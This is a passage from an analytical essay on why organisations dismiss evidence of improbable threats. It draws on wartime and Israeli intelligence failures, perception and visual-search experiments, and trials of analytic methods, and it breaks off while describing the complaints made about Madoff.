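This failure was partly due to poor sharing of information. Germany had six major codebreaking organizations, and they cooperated poorly. An army officer kept the captured Polish documents from a counterpart in the high command because the two were on bad terms. According to Meyer, the navy apparently never learned of the Polish success, though he also reports that naval representatives attended some of the later interrogations. The high command did not know about the message from Washington. A prisoner in North Africa told the Germans that the British and Americans had a very large joint "park" of punched-card machines, probably a garbled reference to the codebreaking center at Bletchley Park, but nobody followed up on the report.

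The Germans also had no way to test their belief. The army would not let its codebreakers examine its own radio traffic, so they assessed the Enigma as if operators used it correctly, when in practice operators were careless and sent stock phrases. Several army mathematicians understood the machine's faults. After the war, one of them listed so many that his interrogators agreed that fixing almost any one might have defeated them. Weierud and Zabell describe officials who resisted expensive changes to equipment already in the field. Their resistance would have delayed a replacement even if everyone had accepted that the cipher was weak.

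Allied deception also contributed. Commanders could use Enigma intelligence only if a second source could plausibly explain what they knew, so an aircraft would usually "discover" a target before ships attacked it. These precautions made the German explanations more plausible. The Allies were trying to keep the likelihood ratio near 1, so that their attacks would seem about as probable if Enigma was secure as if it was broken.

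The Germans did have some suspicions, and by 1944 they were keeping important orders off the Enigma where they could. Their disbelief that it could be broken seems to have determined which remedies they chose. The German navy repeatedly took measures against spies and stolen keys. It also looked for technical causes. The U.S. Navy's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes how the U-boat command investigated infrared detectors and then radiation from its own equipment.

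The Allies faced the same problem at the same time, because the German navy was reading one of their convoy ciphers. American codebreakers voiced fears about this in February 1943 and had confirmed them by May, according to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another chapter of the U.S. Navy's history. German headquarters made the proof easier by repeating the stolen information in messages to U-boats, which the Americans were reading, so the contrast with the Germans is less sharp. OP-20-G, the American codebreaking unit, conceded in *German Naval Communication Intelligence* that the proof might have been impossible if the Germans had followed their own rules for disguising sources. The Allies were also more willing to believe that someone could break a machine cipher, because they had done it themselves. The Germans had broken several weaker ciphers, but they thought the best Allied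 machines were as secure as their own, so these successes did not make them doubt the Enigma.

### The V-2 rocket

In November 1939 the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous report on German weapons research. It described two kinds of radar, remotely controlled glider bombs and work on rockets, and named a research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, records that officials' main objection was that one man could not know so much unless the Germans had briefed him to deceive the British. The breadth of his knowledge made deception seem more likely, as Mrs Stewart's success at card guessing had.

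But if the report had been a hoax, important parts of it should have turned out to be false. The British confirmed the two radars, and in February 1942 a raiding party dismantled one on the French coast and brought parts of it home. A hoaxer would hardly give away real secrets of that value, so each confirmation should have made the rest of the report more credible. The British nevertheless heard almost nothing more about the rockets for three years, and their failure in this period was mostly a failure to collect intelligence. According to the official history, they could doubtless have learned more if they had thought the matter important enough, but they had more urgent concerns.

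By the summer of 1943, British intelligence had statements from agents and prisoners as well as photographs of Peenemünde. R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, concluded on June 26 that the German rocket was real. His interim report, *Miracle Weapons* (Air Scientific Intelligence, 1943), ruled out planted evidence and recommended bombing the site. It described a rocket about 38 feet long and 6 to 7 feet across, weighing 40 to 80 tons.

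Three days later, Churchill and his ministers heard the argument. Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, ridiculed the idea, and at one stage thought the rocket might be an elaborate hoax to hide a different weapon. He later called it a "mare's nest", meaning a discovery that turns out to be nothing. British rocket engineers worked mainly with cordite, a solid propellant, and a cordite rocket that could reach London would have to be enormous. Cherwell doubted that anyone could build, launch and steer such a thing.

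His doubts about that particular rocket were reasonable. A cylinder of the size Jones gave, filled with cordite, would weigh about 55 tons, well within the range of weight estimates. The real V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons because it burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Both sides were arguing about a weapon that did not exist, and people could mistake an objection to the 60-ton rocket for an objection to any long-range rocket. It is easy to reject an explanation because its details are impossible, but a fair test requires trying other details first.

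The belief about fuel had once been correct. In January 1932 the head of ballistics in the German army's ordnance branch said that black powder, another solid propellant, was the only practical propellant at the time. His subordinate Walter Dornberger kept working with liquid fuels. On October 3, 1942, eight months before Cherwell spoke in June 1943, one of Dornberger's rockets rose more than fifty miles and flew about 120 miles. American writers had been publishing work on liquid fuels since 1919, and German writers since 1923.

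In his memoir, *Most Secret War*, Jones recalls answering the hoax theory by pointing out that a successful hoax would lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would have to be willing to sacrifice it. Other evidence showed that they valued it highly. According to Weapons and Warfare, a deciphered message about petrol rations listed research stations in order of priority and put Peenemünde second. The list did not mention rockets, but such a high ranking was hard to reconcile with the idea that the site was a decoy.

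Churchill's government bombed Peenemünde in August 1943, but the technical error about the German rocket persisted. In June 1944 a test rocket came down in Sweden, where two British officers examined the wreckage and found hints that it used liquid oxygen. The British soon estimated the rocket's weight roughly correctly, and the first V-2 hit London that September.

Cherwell's disbelief is hard to blame for much of the damage, since the government took precautions anyway. Those who believed in the rocket also erred, by greatly overestimating it. They feared a ten-ton warhead, and one estimate put the dead at 108,000 if such rockets fell on London every hour for a month. The actual warhead weighed about a ton, and V-2s killed fewer than 3,000 people in Britain during the whole campaign. Cherwell was right that a pilotless aircraft was feasible. He thought it more likely than a rocket, and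 the V-1 flying bomb did arrive first, in June 1944.

### Torpedoes in shallow water

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it levels out, and in shallow water it may stick in the mud. Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. In February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the U.S. Navy's chief, told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there, to assume that a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water. Kimmel and the local naval commander decided against torpedo nets, which would have obstructed the crowded harbor.

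In November 1940, British aircraft sank Italian battleships with torpedoes at Taranto, in water somewhat deeper than Pearl Harbor's. In June 1941 the Navy Department withdrew its guidance that aerial torpedoes needed at least 75 feet of water. It explained that newer torpedoes had made much shallower dives, and that commanders should not assume any depth of water made an anchored ship safe. But it added that attacks in 60 feet or more were much more likely. Kimmel said afterward that he had still not thought aerial torpedoes would run in Pearl Harbor. Meanwhile, the Japanese fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept the dive shallow, and their pilots practiced in a bay in Japan. On December 7 they dropped about forty of these torpedoes, causing terrible damage.

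This belief did not make an attack on the harbor seem impossible. Bombs did not need deep water, and a bomb destroyed the battleship *Arizona*, which accounted for nearly half of the American dead. In January 1941 the secretary of the navy had written that a war with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and two air and naval commanders in Hawaii had outlined a carrier raid at dawn. The harbor's depth helps explain why the ships had no nets, but not why nobody was expecting aircraft that morning.

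Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* defines a signal as a clue that points to a particular danger, and noise as the mass of irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. The two can be hard to tell apart when a message arrives. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the request by October. It now looks like preparation for an attack, but at the time officers in Washington could read it as a sign of Japanese thoroughness or a way of shortening reports. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Most of the strong evidence in early December pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked.

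Two events on the morning of the attack fit the idea of separate explanations better than the torpedoes do. Before seven, the destroyer *Ward* reported attacking a submarine at the harbor entrance. Soon after seven, an army radar station picked up a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. Naval officers wanted confirmation of the *Ward*'s report because there had been false submarine contacts before. The army lieutenant who took the radar station's call knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. The army and navy did not compare the two reports. Sharing them would have given less than an hour's warning, and the lieutenant did not need to think a Japanese attack impossible to assume the aircraft were the American bombers.

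The historian David Kahn disputes Wohlstetter's emphasis on noise. He argues that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the main failure was in collection. The two views are partly compatible, because a stronger signal would have been easier to pick out. But if Kahn is right, connecting the intelligence Washington already had might only have made analysts more confident in predicting war in Southeast Asia.

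### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had been relying on what Israelis later called the "conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. CIA analysts held a similar view. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, writes that they believed shrewd rulers did not start wars they knew they would lose, and that Egypt needed years to rebuild the air force Israel had destroyed in 1967 (essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, Bruce, 2016).

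Israeli intelligence assessed Egypt's air force accurately but wrongly assumed that Egypt needed a strong one to attack. President Anwar Sadat planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles, and his government encouraged the belief that he was waiting for planes. A monitor can therefore measure a capability correctly and still wrongly rule out an attack if it misunderstands the attacker's goal or method.

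Analysts saw both armies mobilizing and explained it as training, or as defense against an Israeli attack. A supervisor of the CIA's military analysts later told Davis that they had decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened, they decided to wait for "Y". After Y, they did not want to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw "Z", and by then the war had begun. The analysts remembered the earlier signs, but they raised the threshold each time the evidence reached it.

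Agreement between American and Israeli intelligence also looked like stronger evidence than it was. Bar writes that American intelligence accepted the Israeli view that the movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, which took this as confirmation. The chairman of the American committee responsible for warnings twice wanted to raise an alarm but deferred to the CIA's regional experts both times.

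More than a year before October 7, 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas document of about 40 pages that Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". *The New York Times*, which revealed it that November, described a plan to open with rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the Gaza border, and then send fighters through on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider to overrun military bases. Officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's ability. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary.

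The military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had treated the plan as unrealistic. The army had prepared for a raid by dozens of fighters at a handful of places. On October 7, about 5,000 attackers crossed at more than a hundred places, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The night before the attack, the Israelis had noticed several unusual signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in phones in Gaza. Officers discussed the signs by telephone but attributed them to exercises, routine readiness or fear of an Israeli strike, and did not correct their mistake until the attack began.

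Of the four cases, this one is closest to the pattern in the railway example. The same service had the plan, knew about the exercise and saw the signs on the last night, and its people said that Hamas could not carry out the plan. Even so, the inquiries gave at least as much weight to a mistaken view of Hamas's intentions. Israeli leaders and officers believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm so that it could govern Gaza and improve its economy. Hamas encouraged that belief by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad. Israel had also shifted attention to Iran and Hezbollah, and trusted its border barrier. The beliefs about Hamas's abilities and intentions supported each other, since a group that could manage only a small raid would have little to gain from breaking the calm.

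A plan is also weaker evidence than it seems in retrospect. Armies write many plans that they cannot carry out, and Hamas may not have been able to carry out this one when Israel obtained it. The exercise a year later was evidence about ability, so dismissing it was the more serious mistake. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the inquiries, found several of them inadequate, and concluded that the military had failed to give warning even though it held intelligence of exceptional quality. Bar makes a related point about the months after the attack, when Israel used detailed knowledge of Hamas and Hezbollah to devastating effect, though what it already knew about both groups had not produced a warning.

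### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, so people have to interpret it using prior beliefs about how that enemy behaves, and those beliefs will sometimes be wrong. Betts added that the leaders who use intelligence make the crucial mistakes more often than the analysts who write it, because leaders are busy and committed to their policies.

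Betts then examined the usual reforms and found that most exchange one error for another. If analysts assume the worst, they produce false alarms, and leaders stop listening. If a service always appoints someone to argue the opposite case, colleagues learn to treat the objections as a ritual. Collecting more information also brings in more noise. He thought that reform could improve the record slightly, and that governments should arrange their defenses to survive a surprise. Torpedo nets at Pearl Harbor would have been such a precaution, since they would have worked whether or not anyone predicted the attack.

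One reply is that particular people could have prevented particular failures. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argues that in 1973 Israel had enough information, but a few senior intelligence officers were too attached to their own view and kept doubts from the country's leaders. Davis allows for both positions. He blames analysts if methods they regularly use would have given the right answer, and managers if they had pushed better methods aside. He says to "blame history" if no available method would have worked.

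Ariel Levite objected to the choice of cases. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), he compared Pearl Harbor with Midway six months later, where American codebreakers learned of the Japanese attack in advance and the navy prepared an ambush. Levite concluded that good enough information can overcome preconceptions, and that Pearl Harbor resulted more from a shortage of good warnings than from a failure to believe them. Midway was an easier test because the two countries were already at war, so nobody had to be persuaded that Japan would attack. Erik Dahl later compared a larger set of failures and successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He found that warnings worked when they were precise and leaders were willing to listen, while general warnings about an enemy's strategy had little effect.

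These comparisons matter because the four cases in this section can't show how often disbelief was wrong. They are famous because the capability was real. Suppose intelligence services had judged 400 reported capabilities impossible and 4 turned out to be real. Their disbelief would have been right 99% of the time. If they had made only 8 such judgments and 4 of the capabilities were real, it would have been right half the time. A historian who studied only those 4 would find the same dismissed warnings and poor excuses in both scenarios.

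Intelligence services leave few traces when they correctly dismiss a threat. In the spring of 1973 Israel partly mobilized after warnings of an Egyptian attack, against the advice of its head of military intelligence, who thought war unlikely. No attack came, the alert was expensive, and his correct judgment gave his opinion more weight that October, before Egypt attacked. Davis writes that an expert's settled view of a country usually gives satisfactory results because events mostly continue in the same direction. He also notes that the public hears little about failures to foresee good news, such as the collapse of East Germany's government. Studies of missed threats also leave out cases where services believed in threats that didn't exist, as when American intelligence concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, or when the CIA spent years hunting a Soviet mole.

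Case studies can still show how wrongly judging something impossible affects decisions. This mistake led the German navy to guard against stolen keys, and it led an Israeli colonel to disregard an exercise that matched a plan he knew about. But case studies can't establish how often a service should overrule its experts, because that would require a list, made in advance, of everything the experts had called impossible, including the weapons and plans that never appeared.

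## Do people overlook what they do not expect, and what helps?

Experimenters know what was there to find, so they can count both what people missed and what they imagined. The intelligence cases can't provide those counts. But most of the experiments last an hour or two and put the thing to be found on a screen in front of the participant.

### Black hearts and a gorilla

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, flashed playing cards at 28 students from Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, and between one and four of them had the wrong color, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The experimenters started with flashes of 10 milliseconds and lengthened them, up to a full second, until the student had named the card correctly twice in a row. Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize an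 altered one. They had recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they failed to recognize about a tenth of the altered cards even at a full second.

Until students recognized an altered card, they mostly saw it as an ordinary one. All but one of the 28 did this at some point, and one called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Some compromised and reported a purple six of spades, or a six of clubs in red light. Six noticed that the symbols pointed the wrong way for the suit they were naming, but only four of them eventually worked out what the card was.

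Expectations changed quickly. Students shown an altered card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it. Seeing normal cards beforehand did not help, but after one altered card they needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three they needed only 84. Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect. That interpretation is less secure than the experiment's fame suggests. *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one repeat, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their view that the findings do not fit the idea that people resist incongruity.

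In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. This is strong evidence that experts can miss something large while searching for something else. We can learn little from it about disbelief, because nobody had given the radiologists a reason to consider gorillas, and they did not weigh the evidence for one and reject it.

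### Rare targets

Experiments that change how often a target appears test the effect of prior probability more directly. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

In some of those misses, people may have seen the target but pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 adults look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Ten got the usual result, missing 10% of the tools when half the images had one and 31% when one in fifty did. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed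 "absent" out of habit.

That kind of habit is a less likely explanation in a hospital, where a radiologist takes much longer over each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The six presumably knew they were in a study, which may also have sharpened their attention.

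How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Vague targets are even harder to spot, and "anything odd" is about the broadest category a monitor could look for. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the broad targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific ones.

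*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying that one was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell a target from everything else. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported bigger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

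It is also correct, by Bayes' rule, to require more evidence for something rare. When one image in a hundred contains a target, a searcher who waits for evidence stronger than 99 to 1 makes the fewest mistakes overall but misses a larger share of the targets. The extra misses are a fault only if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as it does with tumors and bombs.

### When rarity makes people see more

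Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began calling dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Their judgments shifted in the same way when they were asked whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. The shift occurred even when the experimenters warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

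Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, largely reconciled the two findings. They tested 60 people online and analyzed the answers of 51. Each person judged 200 dots, half of them blue, then 400 dots, a tenth of them blue. When told after each answer whether they were right, people became less willing to call a dot blue as blue dots grew rare. Without that feedback, the same people became more willing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" a lot and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms.

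The effect does not fully extend to searching. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people without feedback did not become less willing to call something a target when targets were rare, but did not reliably become more willing either.

People who monitor for hidden actors usually get lopsided feedback. When an investigation finds nothing, they learn that they wasted resources on a false alarm, but when they miss a hidden actor, they get no correction. If the laboratory results carry over, this should make them demand more and more evidence before raising an alarm. A unit that never learns how its cases turned out could instead start to see threats in ordinary events. Both predictions are extrapolations from laboratory experiments with dots to real monitoring work.

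### How far the laboratory is from linking

In all of these experiments, the whole target is in one picture and the person has seconds or minutes to find it. Nobody has to remember one report when another arrives two months later. The experiments are therefore relevant to the railway clerk's first decision, whether one report deserves attention, but hardly relevant to deciding whether six reports have the same cause.

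Experiments on "hidden profiles" come closer. Each member of a group receives some clues that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by combining the separate clues. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups with divided clues were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every clue, and they spent most of the discussion on what everybody already knew. This happened without anyone needing to think the right answer impossible, which is a reason for caution about the wartime cases, where information was just as divided. Still, the groups had all their clues within one meeting and knew there was a problem to solve.

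### Showing people more targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues published work testing seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and false alarms rose with it. This method broke up long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right.

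Wolfe's group later tested the idea on newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes five sets of X-ray images in which guns, knives and bombs were rare except in the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. A burst of frequent targets misleads people about how common targets are, so they keep expecting them after they become rare again. The same expectation leads them to raise more false alarms.

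A related remedy is to add occasional known targets to the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for a rare T among Ls. People missed fewer targets when the search included "probe" trials, which had a known target and were followed by feedback. In a second experiment people searched for a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the probes. Eye tracking suggested that the probes drew people's eyes toward features of the probed letter without changing how much evidence they required. This limits how much probes can help monitors notice a hidden actor that nobody has imagined, since nobody can write a probe for it.

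A second reader may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which two readers missed significantly fewer targets than one, and another experiment in which dividing target types among several searchers reduced misses. Wolfe's pairs, however, did not find more targets, as noted. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people screen every image. Two readers help to the extent that they make different mistakes, so a second German security officer who shared the first one's view of the Enigma would have added very little.

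### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known remedy in intelligence work is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, report that many American analysts learn it.

The analyst first lists every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, and then lists the evidence, including anything that should have appeared but has not. Both lists go into a table, with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how well that item fits each explanation, and removes items that fit all of them equally. The analyst then reads down the columns, tries to reject explanations, and favors the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether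 the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

For the railway with six signal failures, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Separate faults | An intruder | A form with "no damage" already ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reports of no damage | Fits, though unusual | Fits | Fits |
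| Repair crews confirm by phone that they found none | Fits, though unusual | Fits | Does not fit |
| Two signals went dark at exactly 3:17 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |

The table lets an analyst avoid the railway clerk's mistakes by showing all the reports together and including a column for an intruder, however improbable the engineers think one is. But an analyst who writes only "fits" or "does not fit" would mark the first row "fits" three times and remove it, even though its six reports favor an intruder over separate faults by a million to one. The table also has no place for the prior probability of each explanation. Nobody included a column for a power cut, although it would explain the third row better than any of the listed explanations.

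In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Analysts who had learned ACH skipped some of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing view. ACH may also have made the analysts' judgments less consistent and less accurate.

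*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared newly trained analysts with untrained ones from the same intake. Both groups used clues of known reliability to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. The trained group was better at telling which clues were useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The two papers share two authors and may have drawn on the same analysts, so together they are weaker evidence than two unrelated trials.

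Martha Whitesmith's experiment, published in 2019, found that ACH did not protect people from confirmation bias or from the influence of the order in which information arrived. The order effect matters here because evidence of a hidden actor tends to arrive in pieces. An earlier trial by Lehner and colleagues (2008), *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH did reduce confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.

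A defender of ACH could fairly object that a short exercise with simple numbers is a poor test of a method meant for messy problems. The tribe task, for example, gave everyone the complete list of explanations, so it could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of one they would otherwise miss. That may be the most important step in finding a hidden actor. The trials do not prove that ACH is useless, but they shift the burden of proof onto the agencies that teach it.

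### Combining judgments, and training people to make them

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami got a much larger improvement by correcting the analysts' figures arithmetically afterwards. People often give mutually exclusive explanations probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If an analyst's figures for the four tribes are 50, 40, 30 and 20, they total 140, and the nearest set that totals 100 is 40, 30, 20 and 10. Correcting each analyst's figures this way and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, again found large gains from correcting and averaging. In that experiment, neither ACH nor a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule improved accuracy or helped people handle overlapping evidence.

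Averaging people's estimates removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everybody shares. If a hundred engineers each put the chance of an intruder at about one in a million, so will their average, and an explanation that no one has listed will get no probability. Averaging would probably have done more for Israel in early October 1973, when some officers doubted the official view, than for the German navy.

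Some training also has measured effects. In *Instruction in Information Structuring Improves Bayesian Judgment in Intelligence Analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts problems of the Turing type before and after a short lesson in how to lay out the numbers. Their probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule more closely afterwards. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it did not measure how long the improvement lasted because the second test immediately followed the lesson. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a better design and four years of data from a forecasting tournament. Volunteers who had less than an hour of training in probability were 6% to 11% more accurate than those who had none.

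The tournament's scoring may be as instructive as its training. It penalized forecasters by the square of their error, which gave them a reason to report an unlikely possibility at the probability they believed it had. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticize the popular idea that analysts should try to raise their "batting average", the share of their predictions that come true. Their example is an analyst in 2012 who thinks Syria's president has a 60% chance of surviving the year in office. An analyst judged on batting average will predict that he survives, and has no reason to study the other 40%. Awarding points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome doesn't help either, because an honest 60% earns 0.52 points on average while false certainty earns 0.6. Under the tournament's rule, the analyst's average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

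### Devil's advocates and premortems

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned dissenters with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent prompted more original ideas than any of the three versions of assigned dissent. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth's group found that people who listened to a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied employees and managers choosing what to read before a decision. Real disagreement within the group counteracted their preference for information that supported their views better than an appointed critic did.

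Appointed critics still seem to be better than none. Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. An organization that can't find a sincere dissenter has some reason to appoint a devil's advocate. Nemeth's experiments, however, counted ideas rather than correct answers. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973 but was still taken by surprise in 2023.

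In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique, and in a 2007 article he credited an earlier experiment with showing that such imagining improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), the experiment he cited, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain than when they took it as merely possible, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. It made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future.

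Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself on 178 students, who evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. The experiment could not establish whether the students had been overconfident, so it did not show that lower confidence was an improvement. A premortem does suit the problem of a low prior, because people set the prior aside for an hour while they do it. The railway's engineers could suppose that an intruder had caused all six failures and ask how it got in. They might think of a route worth checking, but they would need to take the prior into account again before deciding how much to spend on it.

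### Why reputation has lasted

Intelligence agencies have done little to find out which of their methods work. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes the American system, in which reviewers grade a random sample of reports each year. They grade eight of the nine official standards of good analysis, including clear argument and the use of alternatives, but leave out accuracy because it is too hard to determine. An analyst can therefore score well for considering alternatives even if doing so never improves a conclusion.

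Accuracy is hard to grade, and a good score can mislead when the actors being assessed are hidden. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It counted 25 as correct, 8 as "not yet proved incorrect" and 3 as wrong. But the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Neither miss lowered the score, because the committee had made no assessment that could be marked wrong.

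Averaging corrected judgments has the best measured record among working analysts. Bursts of frequent targets have worked well for people searching images, though they also increase false alarms, and short training in probability has helped modestly. ACH has done poorly in most of its trials, and the premortem's claim to find correct reasons rests on an experiment that did not test it. Devil's advocates have done better than ACH but not as well as the most successful methods. None of these results comes from people who had to connect reports over months, but the mammogram study suggests a way to test that. An agency could plant a series of related reports among its ordinary ones over most of a year and count how many of its analysts connect them. It would also need to plant unrelated reports that look alike and count how many analysts wrongly connect those.

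## Why did warnings about Bernard Madoff and Harold Shipman stay separate?

Two official inquiries each traced how evidence about one man passed through many offices over many years. Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He confessed in December 2008, after 16 years of complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered patients from 1975 until 1998, when he forged a victim's will and her daughter went to the police. People knew that fraud and poisoning were possible, but they had trouble believing that these particular men would commit them.

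### Six complaints and thirty red flags

H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), his summary for the Senate, lists six substantial complaints. The first came in 1992, when the SEC suspected that an investment company offering "100%" safe returns was a Ponzi scheme. The staff found that the company had placed all its money with Madoff, and they made sure its customers got their money back. They seem never to have considered that Madoff might have taken the repayment from other clients.

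Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, submitted versions of the second complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. A hedge fund manager sent the third in 2003. The fourth was a set of emails that SEC examiners came across in 2004 at another firm, whose employees had worked out that Madoff must be misrepresenting his trades. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million sent the fifth in October 2005, and a "concerned citizen" sent the sixth in December 2006.

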